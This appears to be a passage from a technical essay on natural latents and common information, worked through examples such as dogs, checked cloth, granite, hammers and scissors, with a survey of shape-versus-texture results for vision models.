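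When the team deleted only half of the squares, a transformer scored about 70 per cent, while an older type of network of similar size scored 0.1 per cent, no better than guessing. Both networks received the same squares. Results like these can show that fragments contain enough information to identify the kind of object, but they can't show that the information is missing, because a low score may reflect the network's limits, as with the materials.

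In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues broke the outlines of objects into scattered fragments and tested 50 people and more than a thousand computer models. People did well even when few fragments remained. Most of the models barely beat guessing, and only those trained on around five billion images began to approach human performance. A short fragment of outline has almost no meaning alone, so this task depends on combining pieces much more than the 2019 experiment did. People evidently use both redundant and synergistic information, and an object's category can look like either type depending on what an experiment removes from the picture.

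For dogs, ImageNet scores are also stricter than the claim requires. About 120 of ImageNet's thousand categories are dog breeds, so confusing one terrier breed with another counts as an error, even though the network has correctly recognized that the fragment came from a dog.

### Two tufts of fur

The breeds also matter for mediation. Someone who knows only that an animal is a dog can still learn a lot about one piece from another. A heavy paw suggests a large skull, and grey hairs on the muzzle suggest worn teeth. Breed, age and coat each affect many pieces, and knowing that the animal is a dog explains none of the resulting agreement between its pieces.

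Suppose that dogs have one of four coat colours, all equally likely, and that each dog is the same colour all over. Even if we know that an animal is a dog, a tuft of fur from its shoulder and another from its tail share 2 bits of information, which is the coat colour. Adding the colour to Λ accounts for those bits, but a tooth doesn't show the colour, so the redundancy error for the tooth rises from zero to 2 bits.

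No cleverer choice of Λ avoids the problem. Both tufts show the colour, so any doubt about it that remains given Λ is information the tufts still share, which can't exceed the mediation error ε_med. From the tooth, the observer can work out Λ to within the redundancy error ε_red, and from Λ the colour to within ε_med. But the tooth leaves 2 bits of doubt about the colour. Therefore

ε_med + ε_red ≥ 2 bits

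for every possible latent over these three pieces. "Dog" is too small to explain what the tufts have in common, and anything large enough to explain it is too large to read from the tooth.

Moving the extra properties into B works for some of them, such as coat colour and age. An observer who knows both can still be unsure whether the animal is a dog or a cat, so the test remains meaningful. It doesn't work for breed, because anyone who knows that the animal is a poodle already knows that it is a dog, and redundancy then holds trivially. Making Λ the breed instead of the kind explains more of the agreement between pieces, but two pieces of one poodle still share its age and colour. Making Λ identify the individual dog, as its genome nearly does, explains even more, and a laboratory can read the genome from most pieces. However, Λ then describes this particular dog and no longer just its kind.

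A comment under Wentworth and Lorell's essay describes the same difficulty with whole trees. Two firs have more in common than a fir and an acacia, so knowing only that they are trees doesn't make individual firs independent, and "fir" can't be inferred from an acacia. The set of all individual trees therefore has no natural latent. The comment suggests adding a level, with "tree" as the latent over the concepts "fir", "acacia" and "elm", each of which contains everything that all trees share.

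"Dog" could be the latent over "poodle", "greyhound" and the other breeds in the same way, perhaps with levels in between for groups such as terriers. This gives the general word a place in the theory, but it doesn't help with the paw and the skull, because breeds are not parts of a dog's body.

Extra levels also make it harder to say which kinds should have a latent. Adragna pointed out in another comment that any group of dogs shares whatever makes them dogs, plus whatever else its members happen to have in common. Grey three-legged dogs would then have their own latent. Ten dogs form 1,013 groups of two or more, and thirty form over a billion, so a learner needs a principle for deciding which latents to keep.

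## Checked cloth and granite: objects with texture

Any tuft of fur shows the coat of a dog that is the same colour all over, but a black or white tuft from a Dalmatian doesn't reveal that the dog is spotted. Many surfaces have a pattern or grain that a piece shows only if it is large enough. The pattern also affects mediation, and the effect depends on whether the pattern is regular, like the checks on a tablecloth, or irregular, like the grains in granite.

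### How large a piece of cloth has to be

A tablecloth has red and white squares of side a, arranged like a chessboard. Someone cuts out a smaller square piece of side s from a random place, keeping its edges parallel to the checks. The piece is all one colour only if it fits inside a single check. Its left edge can fall anywhere across the width of a check, and the piece stays clear of the next boundary only if that edge falls within the first a − s. The chance of this is 1 − s/a. The same chance applies from top to bottom, independently, so the piece shows both colours with probability

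1 − (1 − s/a)²

A square piece half as wide as a check therefore shows both colours 75 per cent of the time. Cutting the same piece at 45 degrees to the checks raises the figure to 91 per cent, because a tilted square extends further across them.

To measure this in bits, suppose the cloth is equally likely to be checked or plain, and a plain cloth is equally likely to be red or white. A piece with both colours shows that the cloth is checked, while a piece with one colour leaves some doubt.

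| Width of piece, as a share of a check | Chance of seeing both colours | Average doubt about whether the cloth is checked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 0.90 bits |
| 25% | 44% | 0.74 bits |
| 50% | 75% | 0.45 bits |
| 75% | 94% | 0.17 bits |
| 90% | 99% | 0.04 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 0 bits |

The average falls smoothly, but the claim is about *any* piece, and a piece narrower than a check can land inside a single check and show only one colour. Even a piece as wide as a check may not show how big the checks are. It must contain two parallel boundaries to show that, and it is certain to do so only if it is at least 2a wide. At 1.5a the chance is again 75 per cent.

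So the pattern determines how large the pieces must be before they become redundant. With 2 cm checks, a 4 cm piece is enough, whether the cloth covers a tray or a banqueting table. A larger piece reveals nothing more about the checks, unlike with the gear, where larger pieces kept improving the speed estimate through averaging.

### Where the pattern starts

Suppose the cloth lies flat and square to the table, and let Λ be "red and white checks, 2 cm wide". An observer examines two pieces from opposite ends of the cloth and knows where on the table each one lies. The first piece shows where the boundaries between checks fall, so the observer can predict exactly where they fall in the second. Λ doesn't explain this agreement, because Λ would be the same if someone had pulled the cloth 5 mm to the left.

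The pieces share the pattern's offset, which is where the checks fall relative to the table. A chessboard pattern looks the same after a shift of one square across and one down, so the distinguishable offsets cover the area of two checks, or 8 square centimetres. That makes 800 offsets to the nearest millimetre, so the mediation error is their entropy, 9.6 bits, and moving the pieces further apart doesn't reduce it.

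Adding the offset to Λ removes the error. Redundancy survives for pieces at least as wide as a check, because each contains a corner where four checks meet. Of the pieces half as wide, a quarter contain a corner, half contain only one boundary and a quarter contain none, so on average they leave 3.3 of the 9.6 bits in doubt. (If the cloth could also lie at an angle, the angle would have to join Λ too.)

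The offset is the cloth's position up to a whole repeat, so the question about the surface becomes one about pose. If the cloth could lie anywhere within a range of 20 by 20 cm, 50 positions would fit the same offset, leaving 5.6 bits of uncertainty about the full position. The four identical chair legs created the same ambiguity. A piece that includes the hem can resolve it, but only the offset belongs in Λ because a piece from the middle can't.

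Real cloth isn't perfectly regular. If every 4 cm repeat is off by about 0.1 mm, independently of the others, the total error grows with the square root of the number of repeats. It comes to 0.5 mm across a metre and reaches 1 cm, half the width of a check, only after 400 metres. So on any normal table, the checks at the far end of the cloth still line up with the pattern at the near end.

### Grains of rock

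Granite is a mass of interlocking crystals, mainly quartz, feldspar and mica. A dark grain in one corner of a slab doesn't help anyone predict where the dark grains are in the opposite corner.

In *Determination of the size of the representative volume element for random composites*, Kanit, Forest and colleagues (2003) studied a simulated material that makes this precise. They scattered points at random through space. Each point's grain is the region closer to it than to any other point. Each grain is hard with probability P and otherwise soft, independently of its neighbours.

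To measure how far agreement extends, they used the covariance, which here means the probability that two points a given distance apart are both in hard material. When P = 0.7, this probability is 0.7 for two points in the same grain and 0.49 (0.7 × 0.7) for points too far apart to share a grain, as for two independent draws. Two points in the same grain share 0.88 bits of information even when P is known. If there is only a 10 per cent chance that the points are in the same grain, they share 0.007 bits.

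On the checked cloth, when the offset is unknown, the covariance between the colours of two points does not shrink towards zero as the points get farther apart. Two points one check apart along a row always differ in colour, so the chance that both are red is zero. Two points two checks apart always match, so the chance is one half. If the colours were independent, the chance would be a quarter, but it keeps swinging between zero and one half across the whole cloth.

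Λ for the simulated rock can therefore be the mix of ingredients and the typical grain size, with no offset. Given these, two pieces are independent if the gap between them is wide enough.

A texture is statistically homogeneous if any given local arrangement is equally likely at every location in it. This is why a large enough piece can represent the rest. Homogeneity doesn't guarantee mediation, though, because the checked cloth is also homogeneous when the offset is unknown. The agreement between pieces must also die out with distance. Real granite may not be homogeneous, for instance where a vein of quartz crosses it or the grains get coarser towards one end.

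### How much rock is enough

Engineers can't load a whole dam in a testing machine, so they test samples of its concrete. A representative volume element is the smallest sample whose measured property holds for the bulk. Kanit and colleagues argued that a material has no single representative size, because the size depends on the property measured, how much the ingredients differ, the error one accepts and the number of samples.

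The proportion of hard material is the simplest case. If error means twice the standard deviation, as a percentage of the true value, a sample of N grains has an error of

2√(1.18(1 − P)/(PN))

With 70 per cent hard grains, a single sample needs 200 grains for an error of 10 per cent, 800 for 5 per cent and 20,000 for 1 per cent. With a half-and-half mix, an error of 1 per cent needs 47,000. If each grain had the volume of a 3 mm cube, 200 grains would make a cube 1.8 cm wide, and 20,000 would make one 8 cm wide.

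For other properties, the team computed how simulated cubes of the material respond to forces and heat. These are the sample sizes for an error of 1 per cent, averaging over ten samples:

| Property | Ratio between the ingredients | Grains per sample |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of hard material | – | 2,000 |
| Heat conduction | 100 | 5,504 |
| Resistance to squeezing from all sides | 5 | 13,340 |
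| Resistance to shearing | about 115 | 71,253 |

So the same rock needs samples 35 times as large for one property as for another. The contrast between its ingredients explains only part of this difference, since they differ by a factor of 100 in heat conduction, yet measuring that still takes fewer grains than measuring the response to squeezing.

The team also made the soft ingredient ten times softer. This doubles the sample needed for squeezing, to about 28,000 grains by their fitted formula. They conclude that higher contrast requires larger samples, but the same formula gives about 40,000 grains for shearing, fewer than before. All figures above about 8,000 grains are rough extrapolations, because that was the size of the largest cube they put under load.

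Samples that are too small can also be wrong on average. A small cube came out too stiff when the simulation forced its faces to move as if the material were uniform, and too soft when it applied uniform forces to the faces. Both effects became negligible only above about 1,000 grains. Averaging many small samples will therefore give the right proportion of hard material, but it may not give the right stiffness.

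The proportion of ingredients is encouraging for the claim about pieces. A granite worktop measuring 2 m by 60 cm by 3 cm would contain 1.3 million of the 3 mm grains. If its ingredients were mixed like those in the simulation, a 1.8 cm cube, less than a six-thousandth of the worktop, would give the proportion to within 10 per cent. The whole slab would give it to about 0.1 per cent, which is about 6 bits more information, but hardly anyone choosing a worktop needs that precision. Estimating stiffness would take a larger piece, though probably not as large as in the simulation, since the minerals in granite differ in stiffness by far less than a hundredfold.

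### Posters and coins

A concert poster isn't homogeneous at any useful scale. One piece has half of the singer's name, another has the date, and a third is plain blue sky. If Λ includes all of this, no single piece determines Λ. Leaving it out makes redundancy easy to satisfy, but then Λ describes little more than the paper and the inks.

The result changes if the observer has seen the poster before. A collector who knows a thousand posters, all equally likely, starts with 10 bits of uncertainty about which one this is. A piece showing the singer's left eye may remove all of it, and the collector can then describe the rest of the poster from memory. For the collector, *which poster* is a latent that many pieces determine, and it explains what those pieces have in common. A piece of blue sky that looks the same in 50 of the thousand posters would still leave 5.6 bits of uncertainty.

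Someone who has never seen the poster can't predict the date from the eye, so the translation theorem doesn't apply to this person and the collector.

The face on a coin works in much the same way. Anyone who knows the portrait can recognise it from the nose and work out what the ear looks like. But most coins show the year in only one place, so even an expert can't tell the year from the nose. A larger piece doesn't help unless it includes the date.

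### A cat with elephant skin

Texture was for some time the leading explanation of how image classifiers recognised things. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), then the standard kind of classifier, on pictures in which shape and texture disagreed. A program repainted a photograph of one thing in the texture of another, for example a cat with the skin of an elephant. The team made 1,280 such pictures from 16 kinds of object.

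When people named either the shape or the texture, they named the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, classified by texture 77.9 per cent of the time, including the cat, which it classified as an Indian elephant.

Geirhos and colleagues also repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated what kind of object was pictured. They then trained networks, including the type that adds up evidence from small patches, on either the ordinary or the repainted pictures. The figures show how often the right label was among the network's top five guesses.

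| What the network can combine | Ordinary pictures | Repainted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Patches 9 pixels wide | 70.0% | 10.0% |
| Patches 17 pixels wide | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| Patches 33 pixels wide | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| The whole picture | 92.9% | 79.0% |

The smallest patches lose most of their usefulness when the surface is uninformative, while the whole picture keeps most of its own. After training on the repainted pictures, ResNet-50 classified pictures by shape 81 per cent of the time, up from 22 per cent.

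Later work has weakened the conclusion about texture. In the repainted pictures, the texture covers the background as well as the object, and *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that masking the background changes the networks' scores. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds that people in the original experiment answered by clicking icons that showed outlines, which may have encouraged them to answer by shape.

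Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time. ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83 per cent when they cut each image into nine squares and shuffled them. With 36 squares it kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent. They concluded that the network relies mainly on local shape, such as the shape of one part of an object, which survives in large squares but not in small ones. However, their smoothing removed only about half of the fine surface detail, so the 80 per cent figure may understate the role of texture. A ResNet-50 with more modern training kept 62 per cent in the 36-square test.

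Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, found that many of the 2018 pictures are hard to recognise. When CNNs could choose from all their labels, they named the shape in 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 21 per cent. Kim and colleagues made a new test from separate, clearly recognisable images of shapes and textures. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49 on the new one.

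The older networks' texture bias was therefore smaller than the 2018 experiment suggested, and it depended on their training. This affects the table of patches less, because its pictures don't pit one kind of thing against another.

### Models of 2025 and 2026

Newer models generally lean towards shape. Kim and colleagues found this for OpenCLIP, which learns from images with captions, and for DINOv2, which learns from images alone. Language seems to encourage this preference. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that guiding a network with text during training shifts it from texture towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found that models combining vision and language favour shape by default but a prompt can steer them towards texture, so they evidently still have the texture information.

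In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) gave five such models a picture of an object with an invented name. They then altered the picture step by step and asked whether the name still applied, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Removing many components lowered the models' ratings to between 1 and 2. Changing the colour left ratings near 7 for all but one model. Changing the texture lowered some models' ratings, but less than changing the shape did. Thirty people ranked the changes in much the same order but gave lower ratings. Halfway through the series, their average rating was below 3 for objects with missing components or distorted shapes, while most models' ratings were still between 4 and 6.

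Preferring shape is different from being able to recognize objects by shape alone. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) tested 26 models on silhouettes, including those of 1,160 characters from the Pokémon games.

| Model | Colour picture | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 27% |

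Baranwal and colleagues attribute the losses to reliance on texture. But a silhouette also lacks colour and every contour inside the outline, such as an eye or a folded wing. The silhouettes were also small, at most 200 pixels across. On a set of thin objects, whose outlines show nearly everything, 16 open models lost less than one percentage point on average. The results are compatible with the models preferring shape, if shape includes inner contours. The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

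### Surface and kind

A texture is something that small pieces have in common. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and Kim and colleagues as a pattern that stays recognisable in patches of different sizes. The second definition is close to that of redundancy. So an observer can identify the texture from a piece larger than the pattern, but can identify the kind of object only if they already know which kinds have that texture.

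In ordinary photographs, texture is often a reliable clue to what an object is, and it is easy to pick up. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues examined 10,000 features that a ResNet-50 had learned. Colours and simple patterns were available from the early layers, while whiskers and insects' legs emerged only after much more processing. The features that mattered most to the network's decisions tended to be simple. If a network already gets good results from surfaces, training puts little pressure on it to learn the harder features, even when the picture contains them.

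A 5 cm square of scaly skin could belong to a crocodile or a handbag. If 99 of every 100 such surfaces in a collection of wildlife photographs belong to crocodiles and one belongs to a handbag, an observer who sees the square has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty left about the kind of object. In a collection with as many handbags as crocodiles, the observer has 1 bit left. The skin is the same in both cases, so the extra information in the first comes from the observer's background knowledge B.

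The small average also obscures the case of the crocodile-skin handbag. An observer used to wildlife photographs will mistake it for a crocodile, and seeing twenty more squares of skin will only make the observer more confident, because they all show the same surface. The observer has to see something other than skin, such as the clasp, to correct the mistake.

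## A hammer and a pair of scissors: objects made of different parts

Seeing the clasp can correct a mistake about a crocodile-skin handbag because the clasp is a separate part made of a different material. For the same reason, someone who sees only the clasp learns little about the bag. Many everyday objects have parts that differ in material or move separately, and a piece of one part may reveal almost nothing about the others.

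### Head and handle

A hammer's head is steel or brass and its handle is wood or fibreglass, with all four combinations equally likely. Let Λ be the pair of materials, which has an entropy of 2 bits. For an observer who knows both materials, one part gives no further information about the other, so Λ mediates exactly. But observing only one part leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about Λ, because the other part's material is still unknown.

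Changing Λ doesn't help, because the materials of the two parts are independent. A constant mediates between independent parts, so by the translation theorem any variable that both parts determine must be a function of that constant. The only exact natural latent over the two parts is therefore a constant, such as "this is a hammer".

Two pieces of the head both show which metal it is made of, but a piece of the handle doesn't. By the argument used for the two tufts of fur and the tooth, every latent over two pieces of the head and one of the handle has errors that add up to at least 1 bit.

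A larger piece of the hammer helps only if it crosses the joint between the handle and the head. If the hammer is 33 cm long and the head takes up the top 3 cm, a piece cut from the bottom of the handle must be over 30 cm long, more than 90 per cent of the hammer, to include any metal. By contrast, a cube of granite or concrete a few centimetres wide usually contains all the main ingredients.

### When makers match the materials

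Suppose makers usually fit steel heads to fibreglass handles and brass heads to wooden ones, so that 90 per cent of hammers have one of these two pairings.

| | Fibreglass handle | Wooden handle |
|---|---|---|
| Steel head | 45% | 5% |
| Brass head | 5% | 45% |

The handle now leaves 0.47 bits of doubt about the head instead of 1, so the two parts share 0.53 bits. These are the obvious candidates for Λ:

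| Λ | Mediation error | Doubt after seeing the head | Doubt after seeing the handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A constant | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 |
| The head's material | 0 | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| The handle's material | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0 |
| Both materials | 0 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |

The head's material mediates trivially, but it is a poor natural latent because the handle is a poor guide to it.

Apart from a constant, no other variable computed from the two materials is easier to read from the parts. Any two neighbouring cells in the table of combinations have one part in common. If Λ differs between them, that part doesn't determine Λ, which adds 0.23 bits of doubt. A variable that changes value once on the way round the four cells must change again before it gets back to the start, so it adds at least 0.47 bits of doubt over the two parts. A constant adds no doubt but leaves all 0.53 shared bits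 unexplained.

### Two measures of common information

Information theorists studied this problem in the 1970s and arrived at two measures of what two variables have in common, one related to redundancy and the other to mediation.

In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of two variables as the entropy of the most detailed label that can be worked out from either one alone. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) introduces this idea with two traffic cameras that use different sets of labels. One calls a vehicle a "car" where the other distinguishes a "sedan" from an "SUV", but a lookup table for each camera can translate its label into "light vehicle".

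For the matched hammer, this is zero, because every hammer must get the same label. Some steel heads have fibreglass handles, so steel and fibreglass must share a label. Some steel heads have wooden handles, so wood gets that label too, and so does brass, because some brass heads have wooden handles. Yu and Tan (2022), in *Common Information, Noise Stability, and Their Extensions*, describe the general method, which is to draw a line between every two values that can occur together and give each connected group its own label. They also show that allowing partly random labels doesn't raise the total, even if each part only has to give as much information about the label as both parts do together.

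If makers never mismatched the materials, there would be two connected groups and 1 bit of common information. A mismatch in one hammer in a million would join the groups and reduce the common information to zero, although the parts would still share 0.99998 bits. A definition that tolerates small errors avoids this sudden drop. Knowing the handle's material would leave only 0.00002 bits of uncertainty about the head's, so the head's material would be an excellent approximate natural latent.

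The Gács–Körner measure is also zero when two pieces of metal give noisy readings of a gear's speed, but there, rounding the speed gives a usable latent. The hammer's materials can't be rounded in this way because each has only two possible values.

Pooling many hammers doesn't help either. Suppose one person sees the heads of a thousand hammers, another sees the handles, and each writes down a label. Gács and Körner proved that the number of bits per hammer they can agree on shrinks to zero as the permitted chance of disagreement does. Pooling worked for the biased coin because every flip depended on the same bias, but each hammer has its own pair of materials.

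Aaron Wyner's 1975 measure is the least information a variable can carry about two parts while making them independent. Karakasis and Saad illustrate it with two microphones recording one speaker. Each recording has its own noise, so neither determines the voice exactly, but the voice explains everything the recordings share.

For two-valued parts that mismatch with probability p, Wyner found

a = ½(1 − √(1 − 2p))

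C = 1 + h(p) − 2h(a)

where C is the common information and h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. With p = 0.1, a is 0.053 and C is about 0.87 bits.

The variable behind this number can be pictured as which of two firms made the hammer, with each firm making half of them. One firm normally uses steel heads and fibreglass handles, and the other uses brass heads and wooden handles. Each departs from its usual material in 5.3 per cent of heads and, independently, in 5.3 per cent of handles. The two parts then mismatch in 10 per cent of hammers. Once the firm is known, the head gives no further information about the handle.

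The firm carries 0.70 bits of information about each part. Adding the two amounts double-counts the 0.53 bits that the parts share, so the total is 0.70 + 0.70 − 0.53 = 0.87 bits.

Wyner's measure also gives the minimum size of a message shared by two recipients when the total sent is as small as possible. A record of the materials of many hammers takes at least 1.47 bits per hammer. Suppose a factory sends this record to a supplier of heads and a supplier of handles, using one message for both and a private message for each. To keep the total at 1.47 bits per hammer, the common message needs at least 0.87 bits per hammer. At that minimum, each private message takes 0.30 bits.

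### When the measures agree

The Gács–Körner measure can't exceed the mutual information, which can't exceed Wyner's measure. For the matched hammer, the Gács–Körner measure is 0 bits, the mutual information is 0.53 bits and Wyner's measure is 0.87 bits. For the two slices of bread, all three are 1 bit.

An exact natural latent over two parts exists only when all three are equal. If each part determines Λ, the mutual information of the parts is

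I(X1;X2) = H(Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ)

If Λ also mediates, the last term is zero and H(Λ) equals the mutual information. Either part determines Λ, so the Gács–Körner measure is at least H(Λ). The parts are also independent given Λ, so Wyner's measure is at most H(Λ). The Gács–Körner measure can't exceed the mutual information and Wyner's can't be below it, so both equal it. The hammer with independent materials is a special case in which all three quantities are zero and the natural latent is empty.

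Now suppose that both firms stamp their names on the head and the handle, with the materials unchanged. An observer can then identify the firm from either part, and the firm explains everything the parts share. All three quantities become 1 bit, and the firm is an exact natural latent. Whether a hammer has a natural latent over its parts therefore depends on what the observer can see of those parts and on the makers' habits.

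Without the stamps, the firm is a stochastic latent. Seeing one part leaves 0.30 bits of uncertainty about the firm, and seeing the whole hammer leaves 0.13, so the difference is 0.17 bits per part, or 0.34 bits in total. The best deterministic latent has a total error of 0.47 bits, which is 1.4 times as much. This ratio is far below the factor of 96 that the general theorem allows, but an error of 0.47 bits is still most of the 0.53 bits the parts share.

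### The pose of a rigid hammer

The hammer's head and handle stay fixed relative to each other, whatever their materials, so a piece of either part reveals the hammer's pose under the same conditions as with the chair.

A round handle is an exception, because it looks the same when it turns about its length. The observer can tell where the hammer is and which way the handle points, but not which way the claw faces. If we record the claw's angle to the nearest 10 degrees, 5.2 bits are missing. An oval handle narrows the angle to two opposite directions, so the only missing bit is whether the face or the claw is in front.

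Pose doesn't explain why matched materials agree. The materials can safely go into the background knowledge B, though, because someone who has read "steel head, fibreglass handle" on the packaging still doesn't know where the hammer is.

### Two blades and a pivot

A pair of scissors has two rigid halves, called blades here, each with a cutting edge at one end and a finger loop at the other. When the scissors lie flat on a table, a blade's pose takes three numbers, two for the location of the pivot and one for the direction in which the blade points. Pieces of the same blade share all three, so the blade's pose is a natural latent over its pieces, with the same reservations as for the chair. Even a small piece is enough to locate the pivot well, because the pivot is never far away. With the same measurement errors as for the chair, an estimate from a 5 cm piece misplaces a pivot 10 cm away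 by only about 1.4 mm.

Pieces of different blades share the pivot but not the direction. If each blade could turn all the way round independently of the other, the location of the pivot would be an exact natural latent for the pair, because it would explain everything the two blades had in common and could be found from either blade alone.

Real scissors open only to a limited angle. Suppose we record each blade's direction to the nearest 10 degrees, and the angle between the blades is equally likely to be 0, 10, 20 and so on up to 80 degrees. Each blade has 36 possible directions, but seeing the other blade narrows them to nine. The blades therefore share log₂ 36 − log₂ 9 = 2 bits that the pivot doesn't explain.

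| Λ for the pair | Mediation error | Largest doubt after seeing one blade |
|---|---|---|
| Pivot | 2.0 bits | 0 |
| Pivot and the direction of one blade | 0 | 3.2 bits |
| Pivot and the direction midway between the blades | 2.2 bits | 3.2 bits |

Most people would take "the way the scissors point" to mean the midway direction, but that direction explains less than the pivot alone. An observer who knows the midway direction and sees one blade can work out exactly where the other is, because it lies at the same angle on the other side. Learning the midway direction therefore creates more dependence between the blades than it removes.

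The 2 shared bits resemble the 0.53 bits in the matched hammer. A blade pointing north can occur with one pointing slightly to one side of north, which can occur with one a little further round, and so on around the circle. This chain connects all directions into one group, so neither blade reveals any part of the shared direction exactly.

Someone who picks up the scissors can turn them in any direction, so the scissors' full pose needs seven numbers to describe: six for one blade and one for how far the scissors are open. The blades share five of these: three for the location of the pivot and two for the direction of the pin through it. A drawer and its chest also share five, because the drawer can only slide. Two rods connected by a ball joint share only the three numbers that locate the joint.

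The parts of a longer chain have less in common. The upper arm and forearm share the elbow, and the forearm and hand share the wrist, but the upper arm and hand share neither joint. All three are in roughly the same place, so you can tell which room the person is in from any one of them. But you can't work out the exact location of every joint from a single part.

### Pistons that share pressure but not temperature

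Wentworth and Lorell describe a similar structure in two containers of gas, each closed by a piston. The pistons have the same radius and push against each other. If one gas had a higher pressure, it would push the other back, so near equilibrium the pressures are equal. The temperatures and the numbers of molecules per unit volume can still differ.

Within one container, separate pockets of gas share pressure, temperature and density. Any two of these determine the third through the ideal gas law, so the latent needs only two. Between the two containers, only pressure is a natural latent, because a gauge on either container gives the pressure in both, while a thermometer in one doesn't give the temperature of the other. Pressure therefore corresponds to the pivot of the scissors, and temperature to the direction of a blade.

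Which quantities the two containers share depends on how they are connected. Wentworth and Lorell add that if heat can flow between the containers, temperature becomes the shared latent. If the pistons also push against each other, the pressures match too, and the gas law then makes the densities match, so the containers behave like one for these three quantities.

The equal radii are background knowledge, like the shape of the chair. If there were no air around the pistons and one had twice the radius of the other, its gas would need only a quarter of the pressure to balance the other. An observer could still infer one pressure from the other, but only by knowing the ratio of the radii.

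### Latents for groups of parts

If no latent suits the whole object, different groups of parts could have their own latents. A hammer could have one latent for its overall pose, one for the metal of the head and one for the material of the handle. Latents for kinds can be arranged in levels in a similar way, with "dog" above "poodle".

Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts, called condensation, makes this systematic. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, describes it as close to natural latents because both are meant to explain how an observer should introduce latent variables. The theory allows a separate latent for every group of parts. Each latent contributes only to the parts in its group, and the latents that contribute to a part must together determine everything about it.

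Demski's follow-up, *Condensation and Relevance*, uses a library's card catalogue as an analogy for the record of which latents contribute to which parts. Someone who wants to know whether the hammer's head will rust can look up the latent for its metal without retrieving anything about the handle.

A hammer with a head, a handle and a rubber grip shows why the grouping matters. The head and handle have the same joint size, small or large. The handle and grip have the same thickness, thin or thick, and the head and grip have the same colour, red or black. The three properties are independent, and each is visible only on the two parts that share it. Each part therefore shows two properties, and each pair of parts shares exactly 1 bit.

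No property shows on all three parts, so the Gács–Körner measure for the whole hammer is zero. Wyner's measure is 3 bits, because only a latent with all three properties makes the parts independent. Karakasis and Saad explain that adding parts to a comparison can never raise the Gács–Körner measure or lower Wyner's. An object with many different parts therefore tends to be further from having a single natural latent.

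Condensation scores a set of latents by checking every selection of parts. For each selection, it adds up the entropy of the latents that contribute to any of the selected parts, counting only what each latent adds to the latents for larger groups that contain its group. It then compares the total with the entropy of the selected parts. Any excess is information that the observer has to look up but doesn't need.

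| Parts selected | Entropy of the parts | Total with one latent for all three parts | Total with a latent for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one part | 2 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
| Any two parts | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| All three parts | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |

The latents for pairs have no excess, so they form a perfect condensation. In a perfect condensation, an observer can read each latent from any single part to which it contributes, so strong redundancy holds, but only within that group of parts. Together, all the latents that contribute to more than one part form a weak natural latent for the whole object. In this hammer, one part reveals only two of the three properties, but any two parts reveal all three.

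Two observers, Alice and Bob, with perfect condensations of the same object also largely agree. Alice's latent for a group follows from Bob's latents for that group and the larger groups that contain it. This guarantee is weaker than the one for a single natural latent, because Bob may have put some of the information in the latent for a larger group.

Condensation doesn't solve the problem of the matched materials, however. Separate latents for the two materials are exact for each part alone, but they exceed the entropy of both parts together by 0.53 bits. If the head's material is instead attached to the whole hammer, and the handle gets a latent that records any mismatch, the handle alone has an excess of 0.47 bits. Attaching the firm to the whole hammer spreads the excess more evenly, with 0.30 bits for each part alone and 0.13 bits for both together.

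Scissors that open only part of the way have the same difficulty. Giving each blade's direction its own latent counts the 2 shared bits twice. Condensation works best when a property is either exactly the same across the parts or independent between them, as the blades' directions are when the pivot lets them turn all the way round.

### The largest variable that every part reveals

The other option is to give up mediation and keep the most informative variable that an observer can read from every part. This would be the pivot for the scissors and the pressure for the connected pistons.

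In the exact case, such a variable always exists. It is the label for the connected groups in Gács and Körner's construction, although for an object like the matched hammer it may be a constant. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a version that allows small errors. In May 2025 they published *$500 + $500 Bounty Problem*, which offered $500 for a proof that any two variables have a maximal redundant variable, and up to $1,000 if the proof also settled their question about deterministic latents.

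In their definition, a variable is redundant to within ε if the shortfall for each part is at most ε bits. A maximal redundant variable must itself be nearly redundant and nearly determined by the parts. Once an observer knows it, the parts should also give almost no further information about any other variable redundant to within ε. The conjecture was that all these errors could stay within a small fixed multiple of ε.

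A commenter doubted this because small errors can accumulate. Suppose a crate holds 1,000 hammers, and each hammer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of having mismatched materials. Knowing what all the handles are made of leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about the metal of any one head, so each head's metal is nearly redundant. But a variable that covers all the heads seems to need most of the list of their metals, and the handles leave 11 bits of uncertainty about that list. The commenter didn't prove that no better variable exists.

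A slightly different example disproves the conjecture. Suppose a maker engraves a random 1,000-bit string on each hammer's head and prints the same string on its handle, but the print has worn off completely on one hammer in a thousand. The handle then leaves 0.001 bits of doubt about any single bit. A maximal variable has to account for every bit. If it is the whole string, the handle leaves 1 bit of doubt about it, a thousand times the original error.

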